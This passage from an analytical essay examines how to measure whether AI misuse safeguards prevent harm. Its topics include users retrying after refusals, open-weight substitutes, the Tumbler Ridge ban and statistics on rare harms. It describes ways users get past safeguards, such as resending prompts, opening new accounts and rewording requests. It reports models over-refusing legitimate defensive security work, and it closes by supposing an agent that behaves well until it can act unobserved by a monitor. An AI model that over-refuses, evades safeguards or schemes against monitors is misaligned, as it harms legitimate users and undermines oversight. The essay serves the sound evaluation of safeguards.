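Kireyev treats the lost conversations as a cost to companies that build products on these models. For someone evaluating a safeguard, the same losses could mean that people gave up on something harmful. But the users a developer most wants to stop may be the hardest to discourage. The loss after a refusal from GPT-4o was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a group selected for risky prompts. Among similarly selected users of GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Many other messages after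 a refusal were empty, which made the model try again.

Someone who leaves a conversation may also start another. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) linked prompts across conversations for people who used a chatbot to write stories. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. About 36% of the repeats that followed a refusal got past it. Among people who tried both, repeating the prompt in a new conversation worked 28% of the time, compared with 7% in the old one.

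Together, these rates suggest that about 6% of refusals (17% of 36%) led to an answer when the user resent the same prompt. This excludes users who reworded the request or went to another company. Most of the stories were probably harmless, and people planning a crime may behave quite differently. Still, a developer that analysed each conversation separately would record many users who tried again as having given up. It would also overcount harms, since someone who sends a prompt five times triggers the safeguard five times but usually intends one harm.

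Observing users only after a refusal misses those who prepared for one. Deshmukh and colleagues found that when people used a jailbreak in a series of related prompts, the opening prompt already contained one 83% of the time. Most of these people had apparently planned to get around the safeguard before it fired.

### How good the substitutes are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train away its refusals. If an open-weight model can do what the blocked person wanted, a safeguard on a closed model prevents little harm by a determined user.

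The gap between open and closed models is fairly small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI. It also describes a 2025 test of practical biology knowledge in which OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model.

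More recent evidence is similar. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the best open and closed models score within 0.04 of each other on every metric for computer-security tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026), a finance paper, finds no visible tendency for closed models to move further ahead of open ones.

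The lag limits how long a safeguard can keep a capability from someone who is willing to switch. If it is nine months, a classifier that blocks something only the newest closed model can do might delay that person by nine months. A classifier that blocks something last year's models could already do might delay them by an afternoon. (Benchmarks are a rough guide here, because two models with similar scores may differ a lot on the particular task a misuser needs.)

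Even a nine-month delay can matter if defenders use the time, for instance to patch the software an attacker would have targeted. Less determined people may never switch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case of displacement by an organised group. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The group also ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers.

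A count of blocked requests would include the October refusal as a success, although it didn't stop the campaign. The refusal may have lowered the campaign's quality, but there is little sign that this mattered. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and the user complained in their own report that other platforms had taken down nearly 200 of the group's accounts within days. OpenAI also concluded from its wider set of cases that AI-generated content wasn't the decisive factor in how far posts spread. So the campaign might have failed even if ChatGPT had helped to plan it.

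We know about this displacement only because the user came back to the same account. If OpenAI had banned the account immediately after the refusal, the campaign would probably have gone ahead in the same way, and the company might have believed it had prevented the campaign.

### When a small obstacle is enough

Research on suicide prevention provides the best evidence that an obstacle can save lives even when other methods remain available. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) studied what happened as the gas industry gradually removed carbon monoxide from Britain's domestic supply. The industry did so for commercial reasons, so the change works as a natural experiment.

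| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If all 324 additional suicides by other methods would otherwise have been by gas, substitution cancelled about 14% of the benefit. The share could be higher if something else, such as better treatment, was reducing suicides by other methods at the same time. But suicide was rising in most other European countries over those years, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the fall.

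An even smaller obstacle helped in the Israeli army, which in 2006 stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home at weekends. Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate fell by 40%, mainly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends. The weekday rate didn't change significantly, even though soldiers had their rifles on those days. For many people, a suicidal crisis evidently passes before they look for another method or regain access to the first.

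These results refute the general claim that blocking one route is pointless if others exist. How far they apply to an AI safeguard depends on how long the person's intention lasts. A refusal could plausibly prevent an impulsive act of violence or self-harm in the same way, especially if it tells the person where to get help. By contrast, the officials behind the campaign against Takaichi still wanted to carry it out two weeks later, and they had a budget, colleagues and other AI models.

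Several small obstacles can also add up. If each of four obstacles stops 30% of the people who reach it, 24% get past all four (0.7⁴). But the people who remain are likely to be the most committed, so each further obstacle probably stops a smaller share.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), the police statement issued the next day, lists six victims at the secondary school and two at a home. The attacker also died.

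Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had then reviewed it. They closed it for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released the attacker's name. According to a magazine article summarised in The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the attacker continued to discuss violent scenarios on that account and got past at least one refusal. The magazine article doesn't describe its sources.

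If the article is right, the ban prevented little or none of the use OpenAI wanted to stop. It may also have made the danger harder to recognise. OpenAI's reviewers look for patterns of behaviour over time, but a new account has no history. If the company had linked the two accounts, the attacker's return after a ban for violent content would itself have been a warning sign.

None of this establishes that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. A ban that worked perfectly would have removed any help or encouragement the second account gave, but the attacker might have gone ahead anyway. The provincial government and survivors are suing OpenAI for negligence, so a court may also have to consider what would have happened if the ban had worked. More evidence may become public because the company has lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep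 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

A report to the police could have done more than a ban, because the police can search a home, remove guns or have someone's mental health assessed. But it would have worked only if the police had taken the report seriously and found grounds to act, and if the effect had lasted until February.

Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026) reports several earlier police visits over mental health concerns, some of which ended with the attacker in custody for assessment. Officers had also taken guns from the family home about two years before and returned them after a successful court petition. The article quotes a police commander as saying the two guns believed to have been used in the shootings had never been seized.

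Earlier interventions hadn't prevented the attack, so one more might not have either. But a report from OpenAI might have given the police recent evidence of an interest in attacking people, which could have justified a new search. Whether a search in 2025 would have found those two guns depends on where they were then, which the police hadn't explained in February.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under its current rules, which no longer require a user to have mentioned a target, method and time. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. These statements suggest that the old threshold was too high, but they aren't evidence that a report would have stopped the attack.

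### How many people to report

We can't work out the right threshold from a single case that people know about because it ended in murder. We need to look at everyone OpenAI banned for similar conversations, nearly all of whom presumably never attacked anybody.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, that 2 of the owners would later attack someone, and that the police would stop 1 in 5 of the attackers reported to them.

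| | Reports | Future attackers reported | Attacks prevented | Reports per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everyone banned | 10,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 25,000 |
| Report the most alarming 5% | 500 | 1 | 0.2 | 2,500 |

Reporting everyone prevents twice as many attacks but takes 20 times as many reports. The extra 9,500 reports might be worth making if each led only to a quick check of police records, but they would be harder to justify if each led to armed officers visiting somebody in distress. So many reports could also make the police take each one less seriously, which would lower the 1 in 5 figure.

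Companies do report child exploitation on this scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. But a reviewer judging a violent conversation has to predict what the person will do, because the conversation itself usually isn't illegal, unlike sexual images of children.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process, in which trained staff review what automated systems flag and escalate the most serious cases. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal bans. The share of bans overturned on appeal would give a rough lower limit on the rate of wrongful bans, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. Canada's privacy commissioner, quoted by paNOW, calls the duty to disclose such risks "a separate issue"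 from the company's compliance with privacy law.

### The harm false alarms do

A safeguard's false alarms can cause the same kind of harm it is meant to prevent. This is clearest in computer security, where defenders need to study attacks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them.

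| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models seemed to react mainly to vocabulary. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorised from the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

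These rates don't measure how much worse the teams' defences became. A refused defender can also reword the request or use another tool, so an estimate that lowers the benefit of a safeguard because attackers switch should also lower the harm from its false alarms. The harm may need to be lowered less than the benefit, because a defender in the middle of an attack has little time to look for alternatives, and an employer may allow only one AI product. An attacker can often choose when to start and doesn't follow anyone's purchasing rules.

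The net estimate subtracts one from the other:

*net harm prevented = harm that blocked attackers no longer cause − harm that blocked defenders no longer prevent*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cybersecurity classifier fires 10,000 times in a year, on 200 attackers, 2,000 defenders and 7,800 other people with no harmful intent. With the model's help, the attackers would have caused an average of $50,000 of damage each. A quarter of the defenders, 500 people, find no equivalent help in time, which leads to an average of $3,000 of extra damage each.

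| | 60% of attackers switch | 85% of attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 80 | 30 |
| Damage prevented | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Damage from unhelped defenders | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| **Net damage prevented** | **$2.5 million** | **$0** |

Above 85%, the classifier does more harm than good, even though it still stops some attackers. The calculation leaves out the time that the other 7,800 people lost, and including it would lower the break-even point a little.

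A developer can improve the balance by changing which requests it refuses. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, suggest rating each type of request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A request that defenders make every day and that adds little to an attack should usually get an answer, even if it contains the word "exploit".

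Linder and colleagues ignore the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction but carried out the same actions when the introduction was different. Campbell wants models to take into account authorisation given through the system, but not through text in the prompt. The two proposals are compatible if the developer verifies a security team's identity once, when the team opens its account.

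The ratings come from expert judgement, so they can't supply the dollar amounts in the table. They also apply to one request at a time, so they can miss an attacker who splits a large task into harmless-looking pieces. But using them makes a developer consider the legitimate users it refuses as well as the attackers it stops.

### If the developer would have held the model back

The calculations so far compare a protected model with the same model unprotected. That comparison is unrealistic when the developer would never have released the model without safeguards. This is explicit in a safety case like AISI's, where the developer can release the model only if the safeguards bring the risk below its limit. The safeguards then affect harm both by making the model safer and by allowing its release.

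In the earlier example with 40 novices, safeguards cut successful attacks from 2.0 a year to 0.4, but there would have been only 0.2 a year without the AI. A company that announced only the 1.6 attacks prevented could give the impression that launching the AI made the world safer, even though the launch added 0.2 attacks a year.

If nobody knows what the developer would have done without safeguards, the estimate can average over the possibilities:

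*harm without safeguards = p × harm from an unprotected release + (1 − p) × harm with no release*

Here *p* is the chance that the developer would have released the model anyway. If *p* is 50%, the expected harm without safeguards is 1.1 attacks a year, so the safeguards prevent 0.7 attacks a year. If it is 11%, they prevent nothing on balance, and below that they increase harm by making the release possible.

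This resembles Peltzman's argument, with the developer in the driver's place. Taking more risk because of better protection isn't necessarily a mistake in either case. A driver who goes faster arrives sooner, and a developer who releases a model gives its users something valuable, which may include help for the defenders in the previous example. A full comparison between releasing the model and not releasing it would have to count those benefits too.

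The right comparison depends on the decision. An engineer deciding whether to switch off a classifier on a model that is already public should compare the model with and without the classifier. A board deciding whether to launch a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, should compare releasing the protected model with not releasing it.

However, withholding this model won't reduce the 40 novices' success rate to 0.2 a year if a rival's model or an open-weight one can already help them. If open models catch up within a year, the novices will have a comparable model by then whatever this developer decides.

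## Do common, mild cases reveal anything about rare, severe ones?

Most of what a developer can learn about blocked users comes from common, mild harms such as small scams. The harms it worries about most, such as an epidemic, are rare or have never happened. Some safety researchers expect a safeguard that works on minor events to work on catastrophes too, because both begin with the same mistakes and often only luck determines which one occurs. Others reply that catastrophes have different causes, so even a long record of minor events may provide no information about them.

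Each side is probably right about some harms. Driving too close to the car ahead sometimes dents a bumper and very occasionally kills someone, so fewer dents probably mean fewer deaths. But a developer can't learn whether its model would help someone make a virus by halving the number of rude replies it gives.

### What a record with no deaths can show

Nobody would need to extrapolate if severe events were frequent enough to count. When a harm hasn't happened at all in *n* trials, its rate could still be anything up to about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A harm with probability *p* per trial stays absent for *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

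*p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n*

A million conversations without a harm rule out rates above about 3 per million. If the developer then serves a billion conversations, there could still be up to about 3,000 harms.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

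Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026, just short of the 275 million the test requires, and at millions of miles a week it has almost certainly passed that total since then. But the test also requires all those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's public comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had none, the upper limit on their rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national average. One death would raise the limit to 1.75, and two to 2.3. Waymo's total for serious-injury and fatal crashes is about 3, so it can't have had many more than 3 fatal crashes, unless some are among the crashes whose severity it lists as unknown. Its record is therefore compatible with both a large reduction in deaths and no reduction.

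The national rate is only a rough benchmark. It includes freeways and motorcycles, and it changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By 2024 it had risen to about 1.20, which lowers the distance required from 275 million miles to 250 million.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes much longer than showing it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A larger improvement would show up sooner. If the fleet cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would be enough, which is roughly twice what Waymo had driven by June. (Such a fleet could easily fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance.)

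Waymo is right to count deaths and serious injuries together, because a car that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer than it was if only the injuries were counted. But when deaths are few, the combined figure can still hide an increase in them. Human drivers would have had about 58 fatal or serious-injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, perhaps 3 of them fatal. A fleet with 6 fatal crashes and no other serious ones over the same mileage would show a 90% reduction, despite having twice as many fatal crashes. Waymo's combined total of about 3 is too low for this to have happened, but a developer with a worse record couldn't rule it out.

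### How large a holdout would have to be

A holdout has the same difficulty with rare harms, and it needs more data because the developer has to estimate two rates, whereas Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known.

Suppose the protected and unprotected groups are equally large. If the safeguard does nothing, each harm is equally likely to occur in either group. If the safeguard halves the rate of harm, two-thirds of the harms will occur in the unprotected group. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real halving and only a 5% chance of a false positive. The total number of harms it needs is

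*N = ((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.47) / (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68*

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The other two numbers measure how much chance affects which group a harm falls in, with 0.50 applying if there is no real effect and 0.47 if there is one. Two-thirds of the total is about 46, so the developer has to expect about 46 harms in the unprotected group.

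That number is the same however rare the harm is, but the traffic needed to produce 46 harms is not:

| Harm rate without the safeguard | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 46 million |
| 1 in a billion | 46 billion |

A developer with a billion conversations a day could fill both groups in the last row in about three months. The bigger problem is that the test would allow about 23 harms that the safeguard would have stopped.

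Making the holdout smaller has limited benefit. If only 1% of traffic went unprotected, the developer would know the protected rate fairly precisely, and about 20 harms in the holdout would be enough for the test. But collecting them would take 2 trillion conversations, or more than five years at a billion a day, and about 10 preventable harms would still occur. A very effective safeguard is easier to test. If it prevented 90% of harm, a test with two equal groups would need only about 8 harms in the unprotected group.

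### Emergency braking in mild and severe crashes

Serious crashes are common enough for researchers to check whether a safety device's effect on mild crashes predicts its effect on severe ones. In its November 2025 study, PARTS estimated effectiveness for three groups of crashes, using cars struck from behind as a proxy for mileage. Each group includes the more severe groups to its right. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

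| | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, rear-end crashes | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring together | 4.4% (1.3–7.4) | 10.6% (4.9–15.9) | 12% (0.9–21.2) |

(For pedestrians and cyclists, the first column covers only crashes that caused an injury.)

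Someone who had seen only the first two figures for rear-end crashes would probably have expected an even larger reduction in serious ones. If they had assumed the same 55.3% reduction, they would have predicted 45 serious crashes for every 100 that would happen without the device. The actual figure was 58, which is 30% more than predicted.

Emergency braking prevents some crashes and makes others less severe, so a crash that would have broken someone's leg may only bruise it. That crash no longer counts as serious, but it still counts in the total. This effect alone would make emergency braking look more effective as severity rose, but a second effect works in the opposite direction.

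The worst crashes also often have different causes from milder ones. PARTS suggests that they can involve very high speeds, impaired drivers or other conditions that the system wasn't designed for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 serious crashes happen at moderate speeds and 40 at very high speeds. If braking removes 65% of the first group and 7% of the second, it removes about 42 of the 100, even though it works well in the conditions its designers had in mind.

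Nearly 90% of the crashes in the middle column caused at most minor to moderate injuries, and the reduction for those alone was 57.0%. So the 55.3% reduction mostly reflects fairly mild crashes. The serious group makes up only about 1% of the crashes in the first column, and PARTS warns that other factors could distort a sample that small. We don't know whether effectiveness falls further for fatal crashes, because there is no stable estimate for deaths alone.

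For emergency braking, the effect in mild cases had the same direction and roughly the same size as the effect in severe ones. The other two rows are too uncertain to show a trend. Extrapolating from mild cases would have been less accurate for antilock brakes, which prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

An AI safeguard's effectiveness could also rise or fall with severity. A classifier may catch the most dangerous requests more reliably because they look least like ordinary ones, or less reliably because the people who make them are better at hiding their purpose. A developer can at least compare the safeguard's effectiveness against minor and moderate harms. If it is already lower for moderate harms, the developer has little reason to assume it is high for catastrophes.

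### Counting near misses

Another approach is to count events that nearly caused harm. Traffic researchers use measures such as

*time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed*

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second will hit it in 2 seconds if nobody reacts. Researchers set a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and count every encounter with less time than that before a collision as a near miss. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers can collect them in weeks instead of years.

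*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses doesn't give the chance of a crash. Extreme-value models estimate that chance by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to a time of zero, when the vehicles touch. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this with a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of curves for values beyond a high threshold.

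Suppose cameras record 10,000 encounters under 1.5 seconds, and the number falls by a factor of four for each quarter-second closer. There would be 2,500 under 1.25 seconds and 625 under 1 second. After six steps the time reaches zero, and the model predicts 10,000 / 4⁶, or about 2.4 crashes. If the true factor were 3, there would be about 14 crashes, and if it were 5, about 0.6. A small error in the factor becomes a large error in the forecast because the model applies the factor six times.

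The model doesn't use crash records, so researchers can test it by comparing its predictions with police-recorded crashes on the same roads. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which extreme-value models predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did. But this test requires a large enough number of crashes, and a model that predicts ordinary crashes well may still be wrong about deaths.

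The method also assumes that crashes are an extreme form of the same process as near misses. This is reasonable for drivers who brake a little late, but less so for a driver who has fallen asleep and won't brake at all, because most recorded near misses come from drivers who were awake.

Near misses can be particularly misleading about a safeguard's effect. An emergency brake that acts only when a collision is 0.8 seconds away might prevent most crashes without changing how often cars come within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Someone who counted near misses would conclude that the brake did nothing, and someone who predicted crashes from near misses by extending a curve fitted to cars without the brake would predict crashes that no longer happen. Similarly, a monitor that stops an AI agent just before it runs a destructive command reduces harm without reducing how often the agent comes close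 to causing it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

For a language model, the closest equivalent of time to collision is the chance that a particular prompt will produce a harmful answer. Because models refuse partly at random, a prompt that has produced only refusals can still be a near miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt. When the researchers tried each request 10,000 times, 74% produced a harmful answer at least once.

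In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer to forecast how a model would behave on far more prompts than they had tested. They found that if *p* is that chance, then among the worst prompts −ln *p* tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in rarity. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extended it to rarer ones.

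Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts produce a harmful answer at least 0.01% of the time, and the worst 1 in 1,000 do so at least 0.1% of the time. If *p* is that probability, −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 3.9, so the worst 1 in 100,000 prompts should produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time. A developer that can calculate these chances from the model's own probabilities could make this forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts, even if it saw no harmful answers in the test.

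When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single riskiest prompt, 72% of forecasts were within that margin, and 34% were too low. The margin is wide, but much narrower than the ranges produced by multiplying experts' guesses.

Measuring very small chances by repeated attempts is expensive, so researchers have borrowed a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration:

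*weight of each harmful answer = its chance under the normal model ÷ its chance under the altered model*

If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the normal model and one in a hundred under the altered one, each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as one ten-thousandth of an answer. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of attempts, including those that produced harmless answers, estimates the chance of a harmful answer under the normal model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts than simply running the normal model repeatedly.

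Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested more than 300 events for which they had separate reference values, some with a chance of only one in a billion. With 128 attempts per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. But both models were small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the rarest events were simple, such as the appearance of certain words or word fragments.

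### Where the forecasts fail

These two methods estimate risk for a given prompt. A developer also has to know which prompts its users will send, and the forecasts seem weakest there. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 messages.

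Schwarzer and Niekum trace the underestimates to two causes. The risk may rise faster among the rarest prompts than the fitted line does, or the test may lack a whole kind of prompt that real users occasionally send. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. No method of extending the line can fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare kind.

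This may explain why Jones and colleagues got better results. They had a model write the test prompts for each substance from one set of instructions, so their prompts were probably more alike than messages from real people.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. This reduced the forecasts' average squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 at best on real toxic messages. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer should also check the model with measurements that weren't used in training.

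*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model use an extreme amount of computing resources. It covers 10 open-weight and two frontier models. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so a developer can't use another model's figure, or even reuse its own after its users change.

To evaluate a safeguard, a developer could forecast how many dangerous answers a model would give with the classifier on and with it off. The difference would estimate how many the classifier prevents, including kinds too rare to appear in a test, but not how many would lead to harm. Each forecast extends from common to rare cases of the same behaviour, such as giving out instructions for one chemical. None of these studies shows that a model's rate of offensive replies predicts how often it helps with weapons.

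### When one event carries most of the harm

Rare events matter less if they are only a little worse than common ones. Harm is hardest to estimate when it is heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would cause 100 minor incidents a year, costing $10,000 each, and have a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe. Safeguard A's only effect is to stop 90% of the minor incidents, and Safeguard B's only effect is to halve the chance of the catastrophe.

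| | Expected damage per year | Prevented by A | Prevented by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | $1 million | $0.9 million | $0 |
| Catastrophe | $100 million | $0 | $50 million |

B is worth more than 50 times as much as A, but A would almost certainly look better in field data. Within a year, the developer would see minor incidents fall from 100 to about 10 with A, and not fall at all with B. Ten years without a severe incident would be very weak evidence that B works, since that outcome is 95% likely with B and 90% likely without it.

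Averaging the damage over a decade wouldn't work either. Without safeguards, nine decades in ten would have no catastrophe, and the average would be about $1 million a year, which is 1% of the true expected damage of $101 million. In most of the others, a single catastrophe would push the average to about $1 billion a year, ten times too high.

By the holdout calculation, it would take about 4,600 years with B and another 4,600 without it to show that B halves the chance of a catastrophe. The developer therefore has to judge B by less direct methods, and should report effectiveness separately for each level of severity. A single figure for incidents prevented would be 90% for A and close to zero for B, even if B halved the chance of a catastrophe.

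### People who look for the gap

People who want to misuse a model look for requests that its safeguards miss, a problem road-safety researchers don't face because they can assume that nobody looks for crashes that an emergency brake can't prevent. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to "non-adaptive adversaries", people who don't change their approach in response to what the model does.

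Angell and colleagues show how much an attacker could gain by trying different wordings. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most successful rewording raised a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Suppose one of 25 wordings of a harmful request gets past a safeguard 19% of the time and the other 24 almost never do. People who choose a wording at random will succeed about 0.8% of the time, so a developer that samples ordinary traffic will find the safeguard more than 99% effective. Someone who has found the right wording and sends it 11 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's average is correct for the users it sampled, but the developer can learn little from it about the user most likely to cause serious harm.

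After launch, a one-in-a-million prompt can become one of the most common among people with harmful intent once somebody publishes a wording that works. A forecast based on last month's traffic would then be far too low, even if its mathematics was correct. For deliberate misuse, the time skilled testers need to find a weakness is therefore probably a better guide than the failure rate in ordinary use.

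Mild cases are probably a better guide to severe ones when the harm is accidental than when it is deliberate. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file through carelessness may occasionally delete a whole database the same way, and a monitor that catches the first mistake may well catch the second. But an agent pursuing a goal of its own could behave well in every minor case while it waited for a chance to act unobserved. The monitor's record on careless mistakes would then be almost no evidence of whether it could stop deliberate harm.
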